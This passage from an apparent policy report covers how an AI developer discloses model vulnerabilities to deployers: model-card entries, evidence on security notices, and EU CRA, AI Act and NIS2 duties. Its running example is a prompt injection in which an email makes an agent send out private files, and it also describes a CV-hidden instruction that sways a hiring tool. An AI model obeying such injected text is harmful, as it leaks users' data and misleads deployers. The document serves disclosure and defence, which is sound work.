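The date lets people check whether the entry is newer than their download. The entry leaves out the log search and the full results for derivatives because someone choosing a model doesn't need them and the advisory has them. Publishers of derivatives can copy the entry onto their own pages, since a person choosing a derivative may never open the original's page.

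When Example AI releases corrected weights, it should keep the entry, mark it as fixed in the new version, and give the new success rate. Anyone who has the old file still needs the entry, but it can move lower on the page so that new users see current problems first.

### Objections from developers

A dated list of flaws shows when the developer knew about each one, and developers may worry that it will be used against them in court. Their advisories, test results and emails are also dated, so they can show the same thing. A card that still had only a general warning months after the advisory could also look bad, because it would suggest that the developer let new customers choose the model without mentioning a flaw it had already announced. How far a warning limits liability depends on the contract and the country.

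Attackers could also use model cards as lists of weaknesses, comparing several models to pick the easiest target. Leaving out the attack text reduces this risk, and an entry added on the same day as a public advisory reveals little that attackers couldn't already read. The risk is greater for a flaw still under embargo, so the developer has to leave it off the card, and anyone who chooses the model in the meantime won't know about it. This is another reason to keep embargoes short.

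Length is a more practical problem. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that consumer disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people, cost a lot to produce and crowd out more useful information. They argue that model card readers are more technically capable than ordinary consumers, but still recommend against including every possible item.

That reply is only partly convincing, because a small company choosing a model from a hub may have no security specialist. A developer can keep the card short by listing only flaws that would change whether or how someone uses the model, and linking to the advisory for each.

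Chae and colleagues also consider the objection that developers will disclose selectively to look good, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hub. For flaws that already have a public advisory, the hub could simply compare the developer's advisories with its model cards and ask about any advisories missing from the cards.

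## Checking whether recipients acted

Example AI can track how many of its advisory notices arrived, how many people read them, how many acted, and how many products are still exposed. The last number depends on more than how many people acted, because an API customer who ignored the advisory still gets partial protection from the filter, and a bank that acted on it may have overlooked one of its assistants.

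### What the developer can observe

| Stage | Developer's API | Cloud platform | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived | Bounced emails show some failures | Only what the platform reports | Rarely known |
| Read | Clicks on the advisory link, or a confirmation in the console | Only what the platform reports | Replies from publishers |
| Acted | A switch to another version, or removal of a tool | Platform can see a switch of version | New files or a new card entry on the hub |
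| Still exposed | Calls to the old version, but not the customer's own safeguards | Platform can count calls to the old version | Developer can test public derivatives, but not the products that use them |

Example AI may see through its own API that a bank has stopped giving the model a tool for sending email. It can't see a filter in the bank's software or an employee who approves each message, so it may be unable to tell a bank that fully followed the advice from one that never opened the notification.

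The developer can fill some of this gap by asking customers what they did. The advisory could link to a short form with answers such as "restricted", "not affected" and "accepted the risk". Many customers won't reply, but some of them may still have acted. When researchers emailed network operators about the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, more than 77% never responded, yet 59% of the operators who didn't respond had patched at least one server three weeks later.

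### How much notices help with software

Heartbleed was a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read a server's memory. Three weeks after it became public, researchers emailed a random half of about 4,600 operators whose servers were still vulnerable, then emailed the other half nine days later. After eight days, 39.5% of the first half had patched at least some of their servers, against 26.8% of those not yet emailed. About one operator in eight therefore patched within that time because of the email.

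Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tested notices about three less famous problems. Detailed emails sent directly to operators worked best. After two weeks, they had tripled the share of operators who secured exposed industrial control systems, and raised the share who corrected faulty firewall settings to 2.4 times that of the comparison group. But even with the best notice, at most 18% of recipients fixed anything.

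Two further experiments on websites each left a random group of sites unnotified for comparison. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) covered 44,790 sites, most of them running outdated versions of the publishing software WordPress. *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, covered more than 24,000 sites and tested six kinds of email.

| Problem | Fixed after a notice | Fixed without one | Duration |
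|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated WordPress, 2016 | 25–27% | 23% | About a month |
| Flaws in a site's own scripts, 2016 | 9–17% | 2% | About a month |
| Exposed code repositories, 2017 | 20–26% | 13% | Six weeks |
| Outdated WordPress, 2017 | 16–18% | 14% | Six weeks |

The notices added little for WordPress, where many sites update anyway. They mattered more for flaws in a site's own scripts, which the owners probably didn't know about. A prompt injection that only the developer has measured is more like those script flaws, since few customers would act on it without a notice.

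The effect also faded quickly. By the fifth day, the operators Li and colleagues had told about firewall settings were fixing them no faster than the comparison group. A second email a month later didn't help. Stock and colleagues found that a reminder after two weeks led more sites to fix exposed repositories, but a second reminder did not.

### Where notices get lost

In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, the researchers sent 35,832 reports, and recipients opened only 2,064 (5.8%). When someone read a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%.

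Stock and colleagues measured the losses more closely by putting a trackable image in some emails. Someone opened the email at 490 or more of the 1,548 sites with exposed repositories. At 129 of those, someone also opened the full report, and 96 then fixed the problem. Another 87 fixed it after opening only the email, so a developer should put the main action in the email itself and not just behind a link.

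Spam filters probably stopped many of the messages. Recipients opened about 10% of those delivered to Google's mail servers, compared with 37% at smaller providers. In addition, 85% of the first emails to standard "security@" addresses bounced. An AI developer can avoid that problem by asking each customer for a security contact when the customer opens an account.

Intermediaries often failed to pass notices on. In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, none of the five largest hosting providers contacted, which were responsible for 2,082 sites, opened any reports. Li and colleagues compared direct emails about firewall settings with reports sent through national incident-response teams. After two days, 9.8% of the operators emailed directly had made corrections, compared with 3.1% of those in the response-team group. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a cloud platform has forwarded its advisory.

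Changing the wording or sender has had less consistent effects. Translating emails into German or Dutch seemed to make them less effective, and some recipients suspected the translations were phishing. Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2025), in *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, tried three senders and three ways of presenting the problem to owners of 581 hacked German websites. Receiving any notice significantly increased repairs.

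### What carries over to models

Most of these emails came from researchers the recipients had never heard of. An AI developer writes to its own customers, so more of them should read and trust the message. But a website owner can often fix the problem by installing an update, while a bank that uses an AI model may have to give up a useful feature. Researchers could also scan websites from outside to see whether they had been fixed, which a developer usually can't do for a customer's product.

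Attackers could have used the Heartbleed bug to steal the private keys that prove a website's identity, so site owners needed to replace their security certificates as well as patch their servers. In the first month, 73% of vulnerable servers were patched, but only 10% of vulnerable popular sites replaced their certificates. Of the sites that did, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

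For Example-4, the equivalent second step is searching the logs, so the developer should ask customers about that separately.

### Evidence from model retirements

No published study appears to measure how deployers respond to a notice about a model vulnerability. The closest evidence concerns forced version changes. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimated that 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after shutdown.

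Not all of these applications had broken. Two people who checked a sample classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure. The study covers public code, so banks' internal products may differ, and it can't count projects that never switched. Still, a vulnerability notice usually has no shutdown date to force customers to act, so developers shouldn't expect a faster response to one.

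Longer notice seemed to help. Only 13% of changes came late for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, compared with 86% to 98% for three Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days. The 13% is probably too low, because the service closed on 26 August 2026, Kim collected the data by September, and Kim found that only 27% of late fixes arrive within a month. Adjusting for that would raise the figure to a little over a third, still much lower than for the Anthropic models.

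If a developer gave a year's notice before retiring a vulnerable version, customers would have time to prepare, but the flawed version would keep running in the meantime.

Some maintainers learned of a retirement only when their application returned an error. Kim notes that emails can go to a contractor who created the account, and suggests putting warnings in the API's responses and in the logs of the developer's software tools. Example AI could attach "see advisory EX-003" to every response from example-4-0115. The notice would reach the running product, but someone would still have to look at its logs.

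### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many warnings start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Automatic tools are especially likely to cause it because they can issue a warning for every outdated component in a product. Kim cites research showing that Java programmers largely ignored warnings about outdated functions and never updated most of the code that used them. Those warnings weren't about security, so they are only loosely comparable to automated vulnerability alerts.

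Fatigue may also explain why one set of notices from Li and colleagues had no measurable effect. The notices concerned servers that attackers were using to flood other sites with traffic, and operators had already received several rounds of warnings about them. But the operators who had ignored earlier warnings may have been the least careful ones.

A developer can look for fatigue by comparing the share of customers who open each advisory. If the share falls over a year, the developer is probably emailing too often. It can also split its customers randomly in half, send each half the same advisory with a different subject line, and use the better line for the reminder. This tests the wording without delaying anyone's warning.

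### The running example

Example AI's notice reached 50,600 of the 58,000 known recipients. If 40% of those reached read it and half of the readers act, 10,120 recipients will have acted (50,600 × 0.4 × 0.5), or 17% of the total.

Getting more people to read the notice would help most. Raising the share who read it from 40% to 50% adds 2,530 recipients who act. Raising the share of readers who act from 50% to 60% adds 2,024. Reaching 97% of recipients instead of 87% adds only 1,160, because most of the extra people still wouldn't read the notice or act on it.

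The total hides large differences between the routes. If the same reading and action rates apply to each, the results are:

| Route | Recipients | Act on the notice | Don't act | Protection for those who don't act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | 40,000 | 7,360 | 32,640 | Partial, from the filter added on 8 March |
| Cloud platforms | 15,000 | 2,400 | 12,600 | None until the corrected model arrives on 29 March |
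| Derivatives | 3,000 | 360 | 2,640 | None |

All 40,000 API customers have the filter whether or not they read the advisory, but they still need the notice so they know to search their logs. On 15 March, 42,760 recipients (74%) have either the filter or their own restrictions. If both platforms replace their copies on 29 March, the number rises to 55,360 (95%). Persuading the platforms to install a filter earlier would protect far more people than improving the advisory's subject line.

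A server-side fix can't protect the derivatives. Only 12% of their publishers act, and each of those must then persuade its own users to act. If 12% of those users do, about 1.4% of all the derivatives' users are protected. The 2,640 publishers who don't act are less than 5% of known recipients, but some may have thousands of users.

### When a notice has failed

*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) lists three obstacles from earlier research: reaching people, getting them to trust the message and convincing them that the problem matters. Each obstacle needs a different response.

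| Sign | Likely cause | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Emails bounce, or hardly anyone at one mail provider opens them | Old addresses or a spam filter | Use the console and other contacts, phone the customers most at risk, and ask the mail provider for help |
| Emails arrive but few people open them | Vague subject or distrust | Send one reminder within a week or two, with a clearer subject and a way to verify it |
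| Customers open the advisory but change nothing visible | Invisible safeguards, unclear advice or a decision to accept the risk | Ask which applies, and rewrite the advice if several customers misunderstood it |
| A platform can't say how many customers it notified | It may not have forwarded the notice | Contact its security team and invoke any forwarding duty in the contract |
| Calls to a vulnerable version continue | Nobody maintains the product, or switching is difficult | Add a warning to API responses, offer help, then set a retirement date |
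| A derivative still fails the test | The publisher is inactive or can't retrain it | Ask the hub to put a warning on its page |

If the danger is serious enough, a developer can restrict recipients' access until they act. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied quarantine, in which a network operator isolates a vulnerable system until its owner fixes it. Example AI could impose a narrower restriction, blocking requests that combine outside emails with a tool for sending messages until the customer confirms that it has added safeguards. This would break some products that were already safe, so it makes most sense when attacks are under way.

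Some customers will read the advisory and reasonably decide to do nothing. When Stock and colleagues asked the owners of 360 unfixed WordPress sites why they had not acted, only 15 replied, and six of them thought a fix was unnecessary, for example because they planned to stop using WordPress. A deployer whose assistant reads only its own staff's documents might give a similar answer about Example-4. The developer should record that answer and send no more reminders unless the risk changes.

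## What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

Example AI has sent all its warnings so far by choice. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) makes some warnings compulsory, including a notice to users when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. The CRA sets security duties for "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software together with the remote processing that belongs to them. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the others begin on 11 December 2027. The CRA probably doesn't cover models that customers only reach over the internet, which would leave many AI developers with fewer duties.

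### Which AI products the CRA covers

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to software that a company supplies on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even if the company charges nothing. The European Commission published guidance on the CRA, C(2026) 5252, on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that the CRA covers software only if users download, install or otherwise receive it to operate on their side. Software that users access remotely normally falls outside the CRA. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the authorities enforcing the CRA are expected to consult it.

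Remote processing counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for designing and developing the software that does it, and if the product cannot perform one of its functions without that processing. The European Union gives the example of a mobile app that needs an API from the app's own manufacturer. It excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

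| Product | Probable position | How firm this is |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model API | Outside | The guidance points clearly this way, but client libraries complicate it |
| Chatbot in a browser | Outside | The guidance points clearly this way |
| Installed coding agent that calls its maker's model | Agent and model service both inside | The text settles the agent; the model service is an inference |
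| Deployer's installed app that calls another company's model | App inside, model outside | The text settles both, unless the deployer commissioned the model |
| Weights under a free licence | Outside, or subject to lighter duties | Inference |
| Weights under a restricted licence | Inside, if the release is commercial | Inference |

Client libraries might bring hosted APIs under the Act. Developers often give API customers a small package of code that sends requests to the model. Customers install this package, and it does nothing without the developer's API, so an authority could treat the library as the product and the API as its remote data processing. The Act's definitions don't rule out this reading, but it may not succeed because it would cover many services that the guidance seems to leave out.

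An installed coding agent is much closer to the mobile-app example. If the agent can't work without its developer's model, the service that runs the model is presumably part of the product. The developer could then have to notify the agent's users of an exploited flaw, but not have to notify its API customers of the same flaw.

If a bank offers its customers a mobile app that calls another company's model, the bank is the app's manufacturer, and the model's developer has no duties under the CRA for that app. The developer might have duties if it built a custom model on the bank's behalf. An assistant that the bank builds only for its own staff probably falls outside the CRA, because the bank doesn't supply it to anyone.

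### Released weights

It is unclear whether model weights are software. The European Union defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) defines computer code as either instructions that a processor executes directly or source code in a programming language. Weights are numbers that such code uses. A release that includes code for running the model therefore contains software, but a file of weights alone might not.

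If weights are software, a developer's duties under the CRA depend partly on the licence. The CRA treats free and open-source software as being on the market only if somebody charges for it or makes money from it in another way. A licence that restricts how people may use a model, as Google's Gemma licence does, doesn't grant the rights that the definition of open source requires. A company that releases weights under such a licence as part of its business would probably have a manufacturer's full duties, even if the download is free.

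A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 may not be enough to avoid those duties. The publisher must also share the source code openly, and nobody has settled what a model's source code is. It could mean only the weights and the code that runs them, or also the training code and data, which many developers keep private. Orrick also reports that free software counts as being on the market if it helps monetise other products or services. Weights that a developer gives away to attract customers to its paid API might qualify.

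The guidance is more lenient about free "community versions" of paid software. A company that offers both has only the lighter duties of an open-source steward for the free version. Stewards are organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. It is also unclear whether free model weights offered alongside a paid API count as a community version.

These rules complicate matters for developers who want to collect email addresses to warn people who download their weights. The guidance doesn't treat software as open source if the publisher restricts access to the source code or attaches conditions to it. Requiring personal data can also make a free release commercial, unless the publisher uses the data exclusively to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A developer could argue that it met this exception if it used the addresses only for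 security notices, but not if it also sent marketing emails.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of at least the part they changed. An individual who publishes a free derivative of a model probably falls outside the CRA. Hugging Face doesn't become a distributor just by hosting the files.

The Commission has left many details for later. According to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*, the final guidance uses 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts. The March draft had five use cases on remote processing, none with a title that mentions an AI model: a banking app, a smart thermostat, an e-reader, an industrial robot and a cellular network. Orrick reports that the Commission may cover the overlap with the AI Act in future guidance. The clearest AI case in the regulation is "smart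 home general purpose virtual assistants", which the European Union lists among the important products that need stricter checks before sale.

### Duties since September 2026

A manufacturer must report an actively exploited vulnerability to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). It submits the report to both at once through a single online platform. The CSIRT then forwards the report to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. Manufacturers report severe incidents the same way, but the final report has a different deadline.

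| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The early warning can be brief, but it should name the countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available. The fuller notification describes the general nature of the vulnerability and the attack, and what users can do in response. The final report covers the vulnerability's severity and impact, the fix, and anything known about the attacker.

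A severe incident involves a threat to the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance processes. The European Union gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel for security updates. An attacker who replaced a developer's official weights with a copy containing a trojan would probably also cause a severe incident, if the weights are a covered product.

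Article 14(8) sets out the most important duty for deployers. After becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, the manufacturer must inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If necessary, it must also tell them how to limit the harm. Where appropriate, it should use a machine-readable format, so CSAF would be a sensible choice.

Article 14(8) sets no deadline in hours for this notice. If the manufacturer doesn't inform users "in a timely manner", a CSIRT may do so when that is proportionate and necessary. The CRA also doesn't define "user". A bank that installs a vendor's agent is presumably a user, but it is less clear whether the bank's customers are. It is also unclear whether the affected users are only those who have been attacked or everyone with the vulnerable version. A manufacturer that can't tell who has been attacked should notify everyone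 with that version.

The reporting duties also cover products that were already on the market. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the duties continue even after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but manufacturers don't have to search their old products for exploited vulnerabilities. If a developer learns of attacks on an installed agent that it stopped supporting two years ago, it must report them, though it may no longer have to fix the flaw.

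Open-source stewards have a narrower duty to notify users. If they are involved in developing the software, they must report exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities. But Article 24 requires them to notify users only when a severe incident affects the systems they provide for development. If a developer counts as a steward for the weights it releases for free, and attackers exploit a prompt injection vulnerability in them, the developer may have to notify ENISA but not deployers.

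### When a jailbreak or prompt injection is "actively exploited"

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The European Union excludes vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing. Amazon's discovery of the Fable 5 jailbreak, for example, would not have been reportable as an actively exploited vulnerability, even if the CRA had covered the model and the reporting duties had begun.

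A successful prompt injection fits the definition well. If a stranger's email makes an installed assistant send out private files, a malicious actor has exploited a weakness in the product without the owner's permission. It shouldn't matter that the weakness is in the model's behaviour and not in ordinary code, because the European Union counts data poisoning and adversarial attacks as "AI specific vulnerabilities" in its rules for high-risk AI products.

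It is less clear whether jailbreaks must be reported. Someone who jailbreaks an agent on their own computer has the computer owner's permission, but not the developer's permission to defeat safeguards on its servers, and the developer could be the relevant system owner. The exploitation should also have led to a security breach affecting users or other people. If the jailbreaker uses the agent to write malware and then attacks a hospital, it is debatable whether the breach resulted from the flaw in the agent or from the malware. The case for reporting is much stronger if they use the agent's own access to read another customer's files.

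A manufacturer can report voluntarily, and Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering this when it is unclear how to classify an event. A voluntary report doesn't create new obligations for the company that sends it.

The 24 hours begin when a company becomes aware of the problem. Orrick reports that the Commission wants companies to interpret "becoming aware" as they would under existing EU rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents and personal-data breaches. Under the data-protection guidelines, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. It can therefore investigate a suspicion briefly before the 24 hours begin, but it shouldn't wait until it understands the whole attack.

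Under this definition, a manufacturer may need information from another company to complete its report. Suppose attackers exploit an injection through a bank's mobile app that uses Example-4. The bank is the manufacturer, so it has 72 hours to describe the general nature of the vulnerability and the measures users can take. But Example AI may be the only company that knows why the attack works, and the CRA doesn't require it to tell the bank. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) predicts that the reporting rules will increase pressure on companies to disclose vulnerabilities to customers as well as regulators. Deployers that make their own apps now have a good reason to ask for that disclosure in their contracts with model developers.

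### Duties that begin in December 2027

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of covered products will have several further duties under Article 13 and Annex I:

- They must fix vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk, and normally provide security updates free of charge.
- With each security update, they must send an advisory message that gives users the relevant information, including any action to take.
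- Once an update is available, they must publish a description of the vulnerability, the affected product, the impact, the severity and how to remedy it. In justified cases they can delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update.
- If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and share any fix they have developed.

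The publication duty covers only vulnerabilities that the manufacturer has fixed. This suits ordinary software better than models, whose flaws often have no complete fix. Article 14(8) requires manufacturers to notify users only after an attack. A manufacturer that finds a serious injection flaw in its own tests can therefore comply with both duties without telling users about it for months.

Two other provisions partly fill the gap. A product's instructions must mention known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. This resembles the limitations section of a model card, so it mainly helps new users. Recital 56 says more generally that manufacturers should inform users about vulnerabilities without delay, but a recital explains a law's purpose and doesn't create a duty by itself.

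It is also uncertain whether a filter on a developer's servers is a "security update". If it is, the developer will have to publish information about the vulnerability it addresses, which would limit silent mitigation for covered products. If it isn't, the developer could argue that it has nothing to publish. The first reading makes more sense, since the CRA treats remote processing as part of the product, but the annex seems to have been written for installable patches.

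The duty to report flaws in components runs up the supply chain. A company that builds an installed agent on someone else's weights will have to tell the weights' developer about any injection vulnerability it finds. The developer has no duty to tell that company about flaws the developer finds, unless the weights are a covered product and one of the notice duties applies.

A product must also have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when it reaches the market, if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. That could be difficult for any agent that reads outside material. Example AI's filter still lets 2% of injection attempts through, and on a strict reading, an agent with that weakness couldn't be sold. Orrick's summary suggests a less strict test, under which manufacturers must reduce the remaining risk far enough to meet the requirements. Requiring a person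 to approve outgoing messages might be enough. Manufacturers that can't reduce the risk enough may have to change the product's design or intended purpose.

Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these further duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. A security update that only lowers risk doesn't normally count as a substantial modification. Moving an agent to a new model with new abilities might count, because it could change the product's purpose or increase the risk. Since AI developers replace their models often, many installed agents could lose this exemption soon after that date.

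### A timeline for an installed agent

In the running example, 55,000 of the 58,000 known recipients (95%) reach the model through an API or a cloud platform, so the CRA probably gives them no right to a notice from Example AI. Example AI also knew of no attacks. The CRA would therefore not have required it to send advisory EX-003.

Suppose Example AI also sells Example Agent, an installed assistant that reads its user's email and calls Example-4 on the company's servers. Assume the events take place in 2027, the agent was on the EU market before then, and someone attacks it two days after the filter goes live.

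| Date | Event or deadline | Duty under the CRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Example AI's testers measure a 12% success rate | No report, because nobody malicious has used the flaw |
| 8 March | The filter cuts the rate to 2% | No report |
| 10 March, 09:00 | A customer reports messages that nobody asked for | Example AI investigates |
| 10 March, 15:00 | Logs show that a stranger's email made the agent send out private files | Example AI is aware, so the reporting clock starts and users need a notice |
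| 11 March, 15:00 | 24 hours later | Early warning due |
| 13 March, 15:00 | 72 hours later | Fuller notification due |
| 22 March | 14 days after the filter | Final report due, if the filter counts as a mitigating measure |
| 12 April | 14 days after the corrected model of 29 March | Final report due, if only the corrected model counts |

The CRA ties the final report's deadline to a "corrective or mitigating measure". The filter mitigates the flaw, so Example AI should submit the report by the earlier date, 22 March, and send an update when the corrected model is ready.

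Article 14(8) sets no deadline in hours for notifying users, but Example AI has little reason to wait beyond 10 or 11 March. It can reuse the advice it has prepared for EX-003. Because attacks have begun, it should also publish that advisory the same day it notifies users instead of waiting until 15 March.

If the same events happened in March 2028 to a version of the agent first sold that year, Example AI would also have to fix the injection without delay and publish details once an update was available. Before selling the agent, it would have had to explain why the remaining risk from injections was acceptable.

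### Penalties and the first weeks

Breaching the duties in Article 13, Article 14 or Annex I can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €500 million. The Act exempts micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and open-source stewards from all fines.

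These fines may not yet apply to missed reports. Under Article 71, the reporting duties in Article 14 start early, but the article on penalties doesn't apply until December 2027, when most of the CRA takes effect. On a literal reading, a company that failed to report an exploited vulnerability in October 2026 would break the law without risking a fine under the CRA. National law could still provide another penalty. Sending a report doesn't by itself increase a company's liability.

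The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page said the reporting platform would be operational by 11 September 2026. On that date, NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page said the reporting obligations had begun. There appear to be no public figures yet on the number of reports, and no public case involving an AI product, which is unsurprising after less than four weeks. Detailed evidence may take a while, because ENISA has until September 2028 to produce its first report on trends. By the same month, the Commission must assess how well the platform works.

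### High-risk AI systems

Some products will come under both the CRA and the EU's AI Act, which sets extra requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 of the CRA lets a manufacturer satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the CRA's, as long as its declaration of conformity shows that it has reached the level of protection the AI Act requires. The AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply.

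If a high-risk AI system is also a product covered by the CRA, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover attempts to change how the system behaves, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. This should make it harder to dismiss prompt injection as outside the scope of security, but it doesn't create a new duty to notify deployers. A high-risk system that customers use entirely through a hosted API would normally fall outside the CRA and have to meet the AI Act's requirements separately.

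### A collection of unfixed flaws as a target

Critics of compulsory reporting object that it gathers details of unfixed vulnerabilities in one place, where spies or criminals could steal them. The reporting platform could hold such details for many products. A report on a product available throughout the EU can reach 27 national CSIRTs and ENISA. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of at least one leak is 13% (1 − 0.995^28), before counting the national market authorities that also receive information. Security agencies may be more careful than companies, but they are also more attractive targets.

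The CRA contains several safeguards for vulnerability reports. The reporting requirement covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, so at least one attacker has the information. The platform may share reports of unpatched flaws only with people who need to know. A CSIRT can delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way. In rarer cases, ENISA initially receives only general information about the product and the attack. On 11 December 2025, the European Commission adopted more detailed rules on when CSIRTs can delay in a delegated act, a type of secondary EU law.

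These safeguards make the objection weaker than it would be against a rule requiring companies to report every vulnerability, but it is still more serious for models than for ordinary software. A stolen report about ordinary software becomes less valuable as users install the patch, whereas a report about a model might describe an attack that still works months later. An injection that only one attacker had been using could also become more dangerous if a stolen report let many others use it.

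A manufacturer can reduce the risk by limiting the detail it reports. The 72-hour notification only has to describe the "general nature" of the exploit, so Example AI could leave out the attack text, as it does in its advisory. It can also mark the report as sensitive, which the CSIRT should take into account when deciding whether to delay forwarding it.

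## Other laws that require telling deployers

Customers who use a model only through an API or a cloud platform probably get no notice under the CRA, so any legal right to a warning must come from other laws. Several of these laws require a company to report problems, but often only to an authority, so a developer could file every required report on time without warning the banks that use its model.

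### Documentation under the EU AI Act

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act imposes the broadest of these duties. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. A model's provider, the Act's word for its developer, must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. The Act calls these companies downstream providers. A bank that builds its own assistant on Example-4 is a downstream provider, but one that buys a finished assistant is only a deployer, and Article 53 gives it no right to the documentation.

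The documentation must give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, input formats, licence and training data. It has no entry for known vulnerabilities or for the results of staged attacks.

According to the European Commission, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

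Developers that sign a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 agree to publish a contact address for downstream providers and give them the current documentation. If a downstream provider asks for more information that it needs to understand the model's limitations, the developer should answer within 14 days unless the circumstances are exceptional.

### Whether a new jailbreak requires an update

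A downstream provider could argue that documentation is out of date once it no longer gives a good understanding of the model's limitations. For example, documentation that describes a model's refusals as reliable is wrong if someone finds a jailbreak that succeeds nine times in ten.

The developer could reply that Annex XII doesn't mention vulnerabilities, and that the Code requires updates only when information in the documentation changes. Researchers also keep finding new jailbreaks, so a duty to record each one would make the documentation too long to be useful.

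The most sensible reading is that an ordinary jailbreak doesn't require an update, but a flaw does if it makes an existing statement misleading or makes the model unsuitable for products the documentation recommends it for. The injection in Example-4 would probably qualify if the documentation recommends the model for email assistants. Regulators or courts could read the text more narrowly.

Even when an update is compulsory, the developer only has to make it available, not email it to anyone. A downstream provider can ask for information, but it needs a reason to. If a bank writes to Example AI on 2 March to ask how often prompt injections succeed, the answer is due under the Code by 16 March, a day after the public advisory. A company that depends heavily on one model could ask the same question every three months.

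### Corrective action on high-risk systems

Article 20 creates a duty to notify deployers, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as tools that screen job applicants. If a provider has reason to think such a system doesn't meet the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The Act sets no separate deadline for informing them.

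The requirements include resilience against attacks that exploit a system's vulnerabilities. If a hidden instruction in a CV can make a screening tool recommend the applicant, the tool might therefore not comply, even if no real applicant has tried it.

Article 20 places the duty on the company that sells the screening tool. If the tool runs on Example-4, Article 20 does not require Example AI to tell that company about the injection. Article 25(4) partly fills this gap by requiring the two companies to agree in writing on what information and assistance the tool's provider needs to comply with the Act. A promise to disclose newly discovered flaws would fit well in that agreement.

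These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies need weren't ready. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

### Threats to customers of a cloud platform

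NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, can require a company to warn users before an attack happens. Under Article 23(2), if a significant cyber threat may affect recipients of a covered company's service, the company must tell them "without undue delay" what they can do about it. Where appropriate, it must also tell them about the threat itself. A threat is significant if it could severely affect the company's systems or its users by causing considerable damage.

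NIS2 covers cloud computing providers of medium size or larger, so it should apply to the big cloud platforms. It doesn't list AI developers as a sector, but a developer's own API might count as a cloud computing service, since customers use it remotely and on demand. The exact duties depend on how each EU country has written the directive into its own law.

Whether the injection in Example-4 is a significant threat depends on each customer's product. The platform may know little about those products, so it would be safer to send the advice to everyone who uses the model.

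This duty could conflict with an embargo. Example AI asks both platforms to keep the injection secret from 1 to 15 March. If the threat is significant, saying nothing to EU customers for two weeks may be an undue delay. A platform could try to comply with both by advising customers to require a person to approve outgoing messages, without explaining why. The directive allows this to some extent, because it separates the advice from the description of the threat. Developers should agree with their cloud partners on how to handle this conflict before they share anything under embargo.

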